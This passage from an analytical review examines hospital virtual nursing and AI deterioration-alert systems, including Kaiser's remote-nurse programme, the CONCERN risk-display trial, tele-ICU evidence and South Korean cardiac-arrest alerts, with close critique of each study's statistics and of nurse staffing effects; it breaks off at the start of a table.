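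Wells and Park put Susan's day together from the experiences of real nurses. We can't tell from it how common such calls are, but it illustrates a safety problem. A bedside nurse who doesn't know the caller has less basis for judging how seriously to take her, and may not know how to call back with a question. Hospitals could fix much of this cheaply by having virtual nurses give their name and number, and by assigning the same virtual nurses to the same wards.

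Wells and Park call the nursing shortage a myth, whereas Muir and colleagues write that hospitals have struggled to recruit and retain bedside nurses. Both could be right if enough people hold nursing licences but too few want the jobs on offer, or if hospitals fund too few jobs. Wells and Park also cite National Nurses United, a nurses' union, which announced in 2024 that its own survey had found that AI undermines patient safety. Both the union, which has members' jobs to protect, and hospital executives, who have budgets to defend, have a stake in the debate.

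One nurse in the Penn survey wrote that managers were trying to count virtual nurses in the ward's staffing ratio, which would reduce the number of nurses on the floor. Others thought the money should have gone to bedside staff. The survey did not compare staffing before and after hospitals introduced virtual nurses, so it can't show whether virtual nursing reduced the number of bedside posts.

If they do, patients are likely to suffer. Muir and colleagues point to more than two decades of research linking heavier patient loads for bedside nurses with worse outcomes. Much of it is observational, and hospitals with more nurses may be better in other ways, but a likely mechanism is that overstretched nurses leave some care undone or do it late, which researchers call missed care. When the missed care is a set of vital signs, the software has no new data to calculate from. When an alert does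 come, an overstretched bedside nurse takes longer to answer the virtual nurse's call.

Both problems may have contributed to the death of the woman on telemetry. Sandau and Funk ask whether anyone saw her during the six hours before her nurse found her. They warn that doctors and nurses may treat telemetry as a substitute for closer observation or as a solution to inadequate staffing, although a heart trace doesn't show most of what a nurse would check.

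The risk depends on how many nurses a hospital takes away from the bedside. For example, if four wards each have 25 patients and five nurses, every nurse has five patients. If the hospital moves one of the 20 nurses to a remote desk that covers all four wards, the others will have about 5.3 patients each. If it also decides that the desk allows each ward to run with four nurses, they will have 6.25 each. The case for adding a remote nurse is plausible in the first arrangement. In the second, the remote nurse may spot more patients who need help, but the ward nurses who take the calls will each have a quarter more patients than before.

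### Who is answerable when nobody comes

Wells and Park report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Remote review adds another person who may be responsible. One bedside nurse in the Penn survey said, "we are still responsible for our patients." Holding bedside nurses responsible seems unfair if a virtual nurse dismissed the alert without telling the ward staff.

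In the United States, each registered nurse is generally accountable for her own conduct, and a hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. How this applies to an unanswered alert depends on how far the message got. Suppose the virtual nurse leaves a message about Mr Hale at the unit desk and moves on to her next alert. She may believe she has handed him over, while the bedside nurse doesn't know he needs her, so neither acts even though both are responsible for him.

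Closed-loop communication, which Sandau and Funk recommend, is meant to prevent this. The recipient confirms that she has understood the message, and the sender keeps trying until someone does. In Mr Hale's case, the bedside nurse would take over only when she says she is going to see him. If she says she can't, the virtual nurse remains responsible for finding someone else.

Some hospital policies make the ward responsible for responding. George and colleagues reviewed the remote monitoring policies of 75 Veterans Health Administration hospitals and drew up a common policy, which requires bedside nurses to respond immediately to urgent calls from remote telemetry staff but leaves each hospital to work out how. A nurse who is giving chest compressions to one patient can't respond immediately to a call about another, so the hospital has to name someone to go instead. If it hasn't, it bears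 much of the responsibility for the delay.

The published cases offer limited guidance. After the telemetry death, the unit's nurse manager led an inquiry that traced the technician's calls, but the account doesn't assign blame to the technician, the nurse or the hospital. Sandau and Funk say the inquiry should also have examined how often staff were supposed to assess the patient. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Pennsylvania's health department cited Jefferson Abington Hospital in 2024 over its virtual nursing monitors, but the citation was for power cords that created a strangulation risk for behavioural health patients.

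Anyone investigating a delay needs to know when the alert appeared, when the virtual nurse opened it, whom she called, who accepted responsibility and when that person reached the patient. Many of these times are missing if the log ends when the virtual nurse marks the alert as handled. If she had marked Mr Hale's alert as handled as soon as she hung up at 2:27, the log would show a prompt response, even though nobody reached him for another nine minutes.

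## Remote nurses who review alerts before the ward is told

When a ward patient's risk score crosses the alert threshold at one of Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California, a nurse in another building sees the alert first. She reads the patient's record and can then call a rapid response nurse, who has no assigned patients and is free to go to the bedside. This programme, called the Advance Alert Monitor, is the closest large test of virtual nurses who review deterioration alerts. Flagged patients were less likely to die at hospitals where it was running, but it is less clear how much of that was due to the remote nurses.

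### From the software to the bedside

Kaiser's software is a logistic regression, a formula that weights each piece of data and turns the total into a probability. Escobar (2020) reports that Kaiser built it from 649,418 past hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated. Every hour it estimates the chance that a patient will die on the ward or go to intensive care unexpectedly within the next 12 hours. According to Kaiser Permanente, it uses almost 100 items in the record, including laboratory results, vital signs and long-term illnesses.

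The software issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%, which produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Its AUC is 0.82 and its sensitivity is 49%, so it misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

In a Kaiser pilot that started at two hospitals in November 2013, ward clinicians saw the scores on their own screens, updated every six hours. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser, before extending the programme, took the scores off those screens and put a remote nurse between the software and the rapid response team. The change was meant to spare ward staff from alert fatigue. Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017* (2018) describes the remote nurses as critical care nurses with at least a master's degree.

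After reading the record, the remote nurse calls the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital to discuss the case. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and speaks to the doctor, who can step up treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse keeps checking the record to make sure these steps happen. The telemetry technician described in the previous section, who was left on hold, had no such way to find out whether anyone had reached his patient.

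AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) puts rapid response staffing at 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital. That keeps one nurse on duty around the clock, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time nurse works about 40 of them. Across 21 hospitals, that is about 88 full-time posts, excluding remote staff.

The rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and document it. AHRQ reports that compliance has consistently been above 90%. If Mr Hale's alert had appeared at 2:16 under these rules, the nurse would have had until 5:16 to deal with it. Kaiser can allow three hours because its alerts are meant to give 12 hours' warning. Three hours would be much too long for a patient already in shock, though a nurse who saw the signs would presumably not wait.

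The remote team's alert load is light. Paulson and colleagues report about 16,000 alerts a year, or more than 16,000 according to Kaiser's announcement of a 2021 safety award. That is about 44 a day, or fewer than two an hour across all 21 hospitals. If one nurse handled them all and spent 20 minutes on each, she would be busy about 60% of the time, and by the queueing formula used earlier an alert would wait about half an hour on average. Follow-up work would lengthen the wait. Kaiser's accounts of the programme don't give the number of remote nurses per shift, so outsiders can't calculate the actual supervision ratio. A flyer from Kaiser Permanente (2024) still describes the same arrangement but doesn't update the alert count.

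### The 19-hospital study

Kaiser started the programme at its other 19 hospitals at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. This let Escobar's team compare hospitals that had the programme with hospitals still waiting for it, and each hospital with its own earlier record. For the periods without the programme, they ran the model on old records to find patients who would have set off an alert. They followed patients until the end of February 2019.

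Of 548,838 hospital stays that began outside intensive care, 43,949 reached the alert threshold. The programme was running in 15,487 of these, and a nurse received the alert, while patients in the other 28,462 had usual care. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the programme group and 20.4% of the usual-care group had died. The researchers then adjusted for age, diagnosis, severity of illness, differences between hospitals and the general trend over time.

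| Adjusted result with the programme running (95% confidence interval) | Patients with an alert | Patients without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk of death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Relative risk of intensive care within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Relative rate of leaving hospital | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

The 30 days run from the alert for patients who had one, and from admission for everyone else.

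A relative risk of 0.84 means that flagged patients were 16% less likely to die. In Kaiser's early figures, from the 2017 nursing report, the odds of death were 32% to 46% lower, depending on the measure. The study that produced the 0.84 figure was larger and more careful. Such studies often find smaller effects, which is a reason to be wary of results that hospitals publish after a pilot.

The column for patients without an alert matters because a remote list could draw attention away from them. Escobar's team found no rise in deaths in this group. The data can't exclude a relative increase of 2%, but on a death rate of 4.2% that would be fewer than one extra death per 1,000 of these patients. The estimated benefit was 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients overall. Patients without an alert took slightly longer to go home, so they may have been slightly worse off.

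Intensive care admissions fell nearly as much among patients without alerts as among those with them, so something other than remote review was probably reducing admissions at the same hospitals. It could have been the rapid response nurses, who also made rounds on high-risk patients. The fall in deaths is more convincing evidence for remote review because it was concentrated among the patients with alerts.

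Escobar estimates that the programme lowered deaths among flagged patients by 3.8 percentage points. Across the 15,487 stays in which it was running, that is about 590 fewer deaths in total. Kaiser's award announcement gives a much higher figure, an average of 520 deaths prevented a year over the three and a half years of the study. That can't be right, because for most of that time most of the hospitals didn't have the system. The 520, which has a confidence interval of 209 to 831, makes more sense as an estimate for a full year with every hospital taking part.

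### Why fewer patients may have died

The unadjusted death rate of flagged patients was lower after activation at all 19 hospitals, but this would also happen if deaths were falling everywhere for other reasons. The staggered start helps separate the programme's effect from such a trend, but Kaiser did not assign individual patients at random. It put the three hospitals with the most expected deaths and other poor outcomes first, in random order, and chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons. The first four hospitals supplied 60% of the stays in which the programme was running, while the last supplied only 71 stays.

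The researchers couldn't identify what staff had done differently. They found no clinically important change in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments patients received or how often patients changed their instructions about resuscitation. If the alerts saved lives, staff may have given the same treatments a few hours earlier. The study could not detect this because it lacked data on exactly when clinicians acted after an alert. Escobar also concedes that a broad change in hospital culture could explain the result.

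One difference was that patients were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care. This benefits people whose deaths nobody could have prevented, but it doesn't explain why fewer patients died.

The dedicated rapid response nurse is the most likely alternative to the remote nurse as an explanation for the results. Every hospital with the programme had one on duty at all hours, who could go to a patient at once without leaving others. The study tested the software, the remote review, the rapid response nurse, the palliative care service and staff training as one package, so it can't show what would have happened if the software had paged the rapid response nurse directly.

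At King Saud Medical City in Riyadh, a wireless monitoring network sent vital signs and warning scores straight to the rapid response team. Before that, ward nurses had worked out the scores by hand and called the team themselves. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) found that resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days after the change. This suggests that a hospital may get some of the benefit without a remote reviewer, but the study compares one period with an earlier one and has no control hospital, so it is much weaker than Kaiser's. However, Escobar cites a smaller randomised trial of automated alerts by Kollef and colleagues, in which stays were shorter but deaths and intensive care admissions did not change.

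Kaiser's remote nurses serve 21 hospitals, and Escobar doubts that many other hospitals could afford the same arrangement. The average Kaiser hospital has about 760 alerts a year, or two a day. If a hospital like that staffed its own remote desk around the clock, it would need 4.2 nurses to review the alerts, on top of the 4.2 who respond to them. The remote nurses could also do other work, such as admissions, but alerts might interrupt it. Kaiser's patients are also insured and belong to a single system that holds their records from before the admission. A hospital that knows less about its patients may find both the software and the chart review less useful.

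### Cleveland Clinic's heart monitors and Duke's sepsis calls

Some of the technicians at Cleveland Clinic's off-site telemetry unit are former paramedics. In the unit's first 13 months, from March 2014, the technicians monitored 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier*, the unit and the ward nurses shared responsibility for monitoring. Patients were therefore not supposed to depend on the technicians alone to notice a problem.

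The unit's best-known result is that it correctly notified staff about 79% of serious events. That figure covers only patients whose heart rate or rhythm changed in the hour before an emergency team was called. Emergency teams went to 3,243 patients in those months. Of these, 979 had such a change, and the unit correctly notified staff about 772 of them. The other 2,264 apparently had no such warning on their heart trace. Counted against all 3,243 emergencies, the unit gave a correct notification in 24%. The technicians aren't at fault, since they can't report a change that isn't on the screen, but a hospital shouldn't expect a telemetry unit to catch four in five of its deteriorating patients. The clinic says the 79% later rose to 84%.

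The technicians warned the emergency team directly about 105 patients, 27 of whom then had a cardiac arrest. Staff resuscitated 25 of the 27 (93%). The clinic compares this with a national survival rate of about 24%, but the comparison isn't fair. The 27 arrests had been anticipated, the patients' heart rhythms were being monitored, and a team was already on its way. The national figure covers all arrests in hospital, including those of patients whom staff found without a pulse. It also measures survival, and a patient can be resuscitated but die later.

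Total cardiac arrests hardly changed, with 126 in the 13 months before the unit opened and 122 in the 13 months after. The clinic also began requiring doctors to give a standard reason for ordering telemetry, and the number of patients monitored each week fell by 15.5%. So the clinic monitored fewer low-risk patients without seeing more arrests. This is useful, but mostly as evidence about who needs a monitor, and the study can't separate the effect of the new criteria from that of the remote unit.

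Duke University's Sepsis Watch is closer to Kaiser's approach. Duke introduced it in the emergency department of its main hospital in November 2018. A machine-learning model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the results on a tablet, reviews the records of high-risk patients, and telephones the emergency doctor. The doctor decides whether to start treatment and doesn't have to look at the software.

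Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied how staff used Sepsis Watch in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). They found that much depended on the nurses' skill in making the calls, such as choosing a moment when the doctor could listen and being ready to explain why the patient was on the list. Counts of alerts and calls don't capture this work, and a hospital that bought the software without nurses skilled in it might get a different result. Published accounts of Sepsis Watch deal mainly with its development and adoption, and give no figures on deaths comparable to Kaiser's. Emergency departments also have doctors close by at all hours, which most wards don't have at night.

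### Tele-ICUs

Remote monitoring has a longer record in intensive care, where the average result is better than the results at many individual hospitals. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which tele-ICUs were associated with a 26% lower risk of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%). The services in the meta-analysis differed so much that the average may not describe any of them well.

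Two studies by Craig Lilly and colleagues are among the most favourable. As summarised in *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care*, the first found that the odds of dying in hospital were 60% lower with a tele-ICU. Few intensive care treatments have so large an effect, which suggests that other improvements were made at the same time. The advantage was large for patients admitted after 8 p.m. (odds ratio 0.33) and uncertain for those admitted during the day (0.79, confidence interval 0.39 to 1.58). Remote staff probably add most when few senior doctors are in the building, as in Mr Hale's case, at two in the morning. The second study covered 118,990 patients in 56 intensive care units and found a 16% reduction.

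The effect was less consistent when researchers looked at more hospitals. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* describes a study of more than 500 American hospitals in which deaths fell overall after hospitals adopted a tele-ICU, but the fall was statistically significant at only a minority of them. Some of the others were probably too small to show a real effect. Hospitals may also differ in how much they let the remote team do, and a remote doctor who can change a ventilator setting is more useful than one who can only telephone a suggestion.

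*Telemedicine in Intensive Care Units*, a scoping review, found significantly lower mortality in 13 of the 19 studies that reported it. That count doesn't settle whether tele-ICUs reduce deaths, because many tele-ICU studies are before-and-after comparisons, with the same weakness as Duke's study of its early warning score. The result can also depend on which deaths a study counts. In *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*, which followed 2,823 patients, deaths in intensive care fell from 7.9% to 3.8%, but deaths in the hospital as a whole fell only from 8.8% to 6.9%, which could have been chance. Some patients who would earlier have died in intensive care may have died on a ward instead.

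Small recent studies have the same difficulty. *Impact of virtual ICU implementation on clinical outcomes* compared 266 patients from a virtual ICU's first months with 264 from after it was established. The average intensive care stay fell from 232 to 198 hours. Hospital deaths fell from 33% to 25%, but the study had too few patients for that drop to be statistically significant (p = 0.064).

TELESCOPE, a randomised trial published in 2024, avoids most of these problems. It assigned 30 Brazilian intensive care units to daily video rounds with a remote specialist or to usual care, and the rounds did not shorten patients' stays in intensive care. The trial is only partly relevant because the specialist joined scheduled rounds and did not watch for deterioration between them.

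The tele-ICU evidence from the setting most like a ward comes from progressive care (step-down) units. In a retrospective study of 16,091 patients, also described in *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals*, 4.4% of those in units with remote support died in hospital, compared with 5.2% in other units. Direct costs were slightly higher with remote support. The two groups of units may have differed in other ways. Progressive care patients are also monitored more than Mr Hale was, so a remote nurse covering wards would have less information.

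### Wearable sensors in Houston

To give its remote staff more information, Houston Methodist Hospital had patients on its general wards wear a coin-sized sensor that measured pulse, breathing rate and skin temperature up to once a minute. Critical care clinicians at a remote desk reviewed the readings and passed alerts to the bedside staff. *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* (Narcisse, Ishaq and colleagues, 2025) compared 656 patients from before each ward adopted the system with 464 from afterwards. All 1,120 had needed the emergency response team and then gone to intensive care.

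The abstract reports hospital mortality of 7.75% with the system and 11.48% without it. The paper's conclusion calls the reduction in deaths statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05. The results tables give slightly different rates, 8.41% and 11.59%. These are probably the right ones, because they match the paper's survivor counts, which imply 39 deaths among the 464 patients with the system and 76 among the 656 without it.

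Patients were less ill when they reached intensive care. Their average APACHE IV score, which is higher for more severe illness, fell significantly from 90 to 84. The improvement was clear by day but not at night. When the researchers adjusted for APACHE score, age, sex and race, the difference in deaths shrank and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.458). That adjustment may be too strict, because if the system works by getting patients to intensive care before they become very ill, adjusting for how ill they were on arrival removes part of the benefit from the estimate.

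A bigger problem is that Narcisse and colleagues studied only patients who went to intensive care. Suppose 100 ward patients go to intensive care and 10 of them die. If a new monitoring system prompts staff to send 30 more patients, all of whom would have survived on the ward, mortality among intensive care patients falls from 10% to 7.7% without anyone being saved. The average patient also arrives less ill. To rule this out, Narcisse and colleagues would need to count deaths among everyone on the wards, as Kaiser's study did.

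The hospital also introduced several changes at once, so even a significant result would not have shown how much the sensor or the remote reviewers contributed. Nurse practitioners began making rounds on patients whom software had ranked as high risk, and staff regularly heard about patients whose deterioration the system had detected in time.

Other studies of ward sensors have had mixed results. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a scoping review, found 12 studies that reported on deaths. Five found better survival and seven found no significant change. Transfers to intensive care fell in 10 of 13 studies, but fewer transfers can mean that staff treated patients earlier or that they kept sick patients on the ward. Sossong and colleagues report that one meta-analysis found fewer deaths while others did not.

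### Virtual nurses who don't review alerts

One of the few controlled evaluations of virtual nurses on general wards comes from Mayo Clinic. Those nurses' job was to help the bedside team, though, and the published summary doesn't mention alert review. Savitz, Frederick and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of safety and care outcomes after the introduction of a virtual registered nurse model*, compared changes at Mayo's hospital in Rochester, Minnesota, which had the virtual nurses, with changes over the same period at its Arizona hospital, which didn't.

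Savitz and colleagues found no significant difference in intensive care transfers, deaths or length of stay, and concluded that outcomes were similar to those of usual care. But the estimate for hospital deaths was an increase of 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.33 points to a rise of 1.18. The upper end would be about 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, several times the benefit that Kaiser claims. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the estimate wasn't precise enough to rule it out. The comparison also ran from 2019 to 2021, and Covid-19 may have affected Minnesota and Arizona differently.

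*A Program Evaluation of Virtual RNs* (Olszewski, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, also found that virtual nurses had limited effects on patient satisfaction and on clinical outcomes such as infections caught in hospital. Penn LDI reports that the Penn survey team could not yet link virtual nursing to patient outcomes either and plans a further study. These findings don't contradict Kaiser's result, since there is no particular reason to expect a nurse who takes admission histories to reduce deaths. But they do mean that a hospital can't cite Kaiser's study as evidence for a virtual nursing programme that does something else.

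### What remote review adds and what it can hide

Kaiser Permanente says that remote review spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions, but at its alert rate they would have few anyway. With one new alert a day for every 35 patients, a bedside nurse with five patients would get about one alert every 14 twelve-hour shifts, even if the software paged her directly. Alerts are rare mainly because the threshold is high. A remote nurse would prevent more interruptions at a hospital with a lower threshold, where the software would also miss fewer patients.

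The remote nurse's more distinctive contributions are probably reading the record without hurry and checking afterwards that the patient was seen. A rapid response nurse can also take time over the record, but not while she is helping another patient. The checking is harder to replace, because someone has to notice when a doctor agreed to see a patient but still hasn't three hours later.

Published accounts differ on whether Kaiser's remote nurses can dismiss an alert without telling the hospital. Escobar and Paulson and colleagues describe the remote nurse reviewing the record and then contacting the rapid response nurse, as if she always did so. According to AHRQ and Kaiser's award announcement, she first decides whether the hospital needs to respond. Under the first account, every alert reaches someone who can go and look at the patient. Under the second, a patient whom the nurse wrongly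 judges safe may get no extra attention until his score triggers another alert or ward staff notice that he is ill.

Neither the 19-hospital study nor Kaiser's public descriptions report how many alerts remote nurses dismissed or what happened to those patients. A later evaluation by Martinez and colleagues (2022) covered all 21 hospitals and 11,723 cases and controls. The summary in *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* mentions better management of high-risk patients and more standard workflows, but not dismissed alerts.

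The main study partly eases this worry, because it counted every patient who reached the threshold at a participating hospital, whether or not the remote nurse passed the alert on. The 15.8% death rate therefore includes any deaths that followed a wrong dismissal, and flagged patients still did better overall. But an average can't show whether a programme that saved many patients also lost a few it could have saved.

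Most dismissals will look right in hindsight, so the percentage of correct dismissals is a poor measure of a nurse's judgement. At hospitals without the programme, 21% of patients who reached the threshold went to intensive care during their stay and 14% died in hospital. Some did both, so between 65% and 79% did neither. A nurse who dismissed alerts at random would therefore be right most of the time.

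A better measure is the share of deteriorating patients the ward is told about. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 alerts concern patients who will deteriorate, and the remote nurse dismisses 400 alerts, including 20 of those 250. Her dismissals are right 95% of the time, but she has dismissed the alerts for 8% of the flagged patients who needed help. With a sensitivity of 49%, the software flags only 49 of every 100 patients who deteriorate, and after her review the ward hears about 45 of them.

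To find the 20, a hospital has to record each dismissal and the reason for it, then check a day later whether the patient died, went to intensive care or needed the rapid response team. This will still miss some errors. If the remote nurse attributes Mr Hale's pulse to pain and the bedside nurse finds his hard belly on her own an hour later, she may get him treated on the ward, and the dismissal will look correct. A second nurse could catch some of these cases by re-reading a sample of dismissed alerts without knowing the first nurse's decision or the outcome.

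In Kaiser's study, patients who never set off an alert accounted for about half of all deaths in hospital, roughly 5,500 of 11,000, because they far outnumbered the patients who did. Many of those deaths were probably expected, and some patients may have died of something sudden that no score could predict. Still, a hospital that judged its safety by how well the remote team handled alerts would leave out about half of the deaths.

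Hospitals may also change which patients they put on a ward once someone is watching remotely. AONL's *Creating Partnerships for Care* (2022) describes how Ochsner, a health system based in Louisiana, introduced virtual nurses on 70 beds at a time when its patients were getting sicker and its nurses less experienced. Extra help makes sense under those conditions, but patients might be no safer than before if managers then treat the remote nurse as a reason to send the ward patients who would once have gone to a unit with more staff. The remote team would still look more useful, because it would be handling more alerts.

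## Alerts and risk displays that go straight to the ward

A hospital can also send the software's output straight to the people who will treat the patient, without a remote reviewer. It can put a colour beside each patient's name, page the rapid response team, or show alerts to the ward's nurses and doctors. Each of these is cheaper than Kaiser's arrangement, but nobody filters out false alerts first or checks afterwards that someone went to the patient. The hospital therefore needs another way to keep staff responding to alerts.

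### A colour that nobody has to answer

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) avoids alert fatigue by showing risk without interrupting staff, so it relies on them to look. Every hour, the software rates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red. The colour appears on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Double-clicking it shows the reasons for the score and how the score has changed over up to three days.

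The score depends more on what nurses do about vital signs than on the vital signs themselves. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who checks a patient every two hours when the ward's rules require only every six. Another nurse might withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually about 90. According to CU Anschutz's *nurses power ai model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, the developers also found a strong signal in measurements taken at unusual times, such as a white cell count at 2 a.m.

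Nurses also write down their worries, but colleagues rarely read these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. The display is meant to show the whole team that a nurse is concerned. In Mr Hale's case, the 2:00 a.m. readings came from a routine round, so they might not have changed his colour on the display. If his bedside nurse had been uneasy enough to check him again at 2:30 and 3:00, the display might have changed to yellow, and the doctor on call could have seen this without a phone call.

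### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the display at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units, half to show the colours and half to continue as usual. Both groups followed the same hospital rules for calling for help. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays of more than a day. The results appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025.

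| First event during the stay | Display (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |

The hazard of death, meaning the risk of dying at any given moment among patients still alive and in hospital, was 35.6% lower with the display. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Stays averaged 158 hours with the display and 173 without it, a difference of about 8.6%. The paper's summary gives 11.2%, which doesn't match these averages or the adjusted ratio of 0.914.

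Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists them among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Columbia Technology Ventures' licensing page for the software, *Clinical decision support system using artificial intelligence*, wrongly states that the trial showed a decrease. The rise isn't necessarily bad, because staff who recognise deterioration sooner may move patients to intensive care while treatment can still help. Rossetti and colleagues interpret the result this way.

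The rise in unplanned transfers to intensive care complicates the result for deaths, because the analysis counted only each patient's first event. A patient who was transferred unexpectedly and died in intensive care a week later counted as a transfer, not a death. Judging by the adjusted ratios, the display units had roughly 100 fewer deaths and roughly 100 more unplanned transfers than they would have had under usual care. If a third of those extra patients later died in intensive care, about a third of the apparent benefit would disappear. Nearly all of them would have had to die to eliminate the benefit, which is unlikely.

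In a follow-up analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from wards with the display were less likely to die in hospital, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. This is reassuring, but it has the same weakness as the Houston sensor study, because extra transfers of less severely ill patients would by themselves lower the death rate among transferred patients. A count of all deaths in each group, whatever happened before them, would be more convincing.

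The trial also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order or moved to comfort care before having any of the events it counted. If the display led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, the trial would have excluded some patients in the display group who later died, but counted similar patients in the usual-care group.

NEJM Clinician reports death rates of 0.55% with the display and 0.95% without it, and calculates that the display prevents one death for every 250 patients. Those rates are unadjusted, and the usual-care group included 12 intensive care units while the display group included nine. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care death rate gives about one death prevented for every 300 patients, which is still a large effect for a coloured icon. The evidence is stronger than Kaiser's in one respect, because assignment was random.

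CoMET, a similar randomised trial cited in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found that a passive display of deterioration risk did not improve outcomes. So putting a risk score where staff will see it isn't enough. CONCERN may have succeeded because it gave doctors new information, namely that a nurse was worried. It may also have benefited from being tested in the health systems that developed it. Columbia University reports that an independent team reproduced the modelling approach with records from 208 American hospitals, but that study tested only how well the approach predicts deterioration, not whether patients do better.

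### If nurses visit less often

CONCERN depends on bedside nurses having time to act on their worries. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says CONCERN "would not work" without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a hospital moves nurses to a remote desk and gives each bedside nurse more patients, understaffing could weaken the warning when patients most need it. For example, a nurse who is worried about Mr Hale but can't get back to him until 4:00 leaves no extra readings in the record, so his icon may stay green.

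This is an inference, since the trial did not compare the score's accuracy at different staffing levels. The trial ran from 2020 to 2022, when hospitals were short of staff, and the display units still did better, which is some evidence against the inference. But the result doesn't show how the score would perform if a hospital permanently reduced bedside visits.

Automatic charting could also weaken the signal. If a mattress sensor records a pulse every minute, the number of readings no longer shows whether a nurse is concerned. A virtual nurse who takes over some of the charting would change the pattern the software learned.

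The developers expected charting habits to change once staff were using the score, and planned to update the model every three months. Rossetti reports that a check after a year at the first health system found no need for an update. The software also emails the team if the amount of data for any variable departs from past levels. This should catch a broken data feed but might miss a gradual fall in visits on one ward. A hospital that uses CONCERN while changing its staffing should therefore check on each ward whether the score still identifies patients who deteriorate.

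### Paging the rapid response team

A hospital can page the people responsible for responding instead of relying on someone to notice a colour. The randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues (2014) tested software that did this in real time. Patients had shorter stays, but intensive care transfers and deaths did not change.

Kollef's trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect on deaths. If 10% of flagged patients normally die, a trial would need about 5,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 16% reduction that Kaiser reported. Still, its results suggest that faster notification alone has no large effect, which makes it harder to credit Kaiser's result entirely to the software.

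Sending alerts to a dedicated team guards against fatigue differently from CONCERN. Bedside nurses aren't interrupted, and responders can treat alerts as their main work rather than a distraction from it. But the team has to be on duty. At Inha University Hospital in South Korea, the rapid response team worked from 7:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, about 55 of the week's 168 hours. An alert about Mr Hale at 2:16 a.m. on a weekday would have come almost five hours before the team started work, and one at that time on a Saturday would have come more than two days before.

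Direct alerts have a more encouraging record in emergency departments. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where departments used a sepsis alert system. However, many emergency patients have only just arrived, so an alert there is more likely than one on a ward to concern someone nobody has assessed.

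### Alerts to ward staff in South Korea

DeepCARS, made by the South Korean company VUNO, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. It uses pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and gives a score from 0 to 100 whenever staff record new readings. In all three published evaluations of its use on ordinary wards, staff decided for themselves whether an alert needed action.

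Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 35,627 ward admissions at Inha in 2023. The model's score reached the alert threshold of 95 in 2,906 of them. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these cases (48.4%), but not in the other 1,497.

*DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) covers 830 flagged patients at Pusan National University Hospital during a national doctors' dispute, when many junior doctors had resigned. The software texted the patient's doctor and the ward's nursing station at the same time. Doctors called in a specialist, moved the patient to intensive care or made a formal decision to forgo life-sustaining treatment in 489 cases, and only observed the patient in the other 341.

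*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70,933 admissions before the software was introduced with 93,828 afterwards, at three smaller hospitals that could not afford rapid response teams. Alerts appeared on the screens of bedside nurses and doctors.

| Hospitals | Groups compared | Deaths in hospital |
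|---|---|---|
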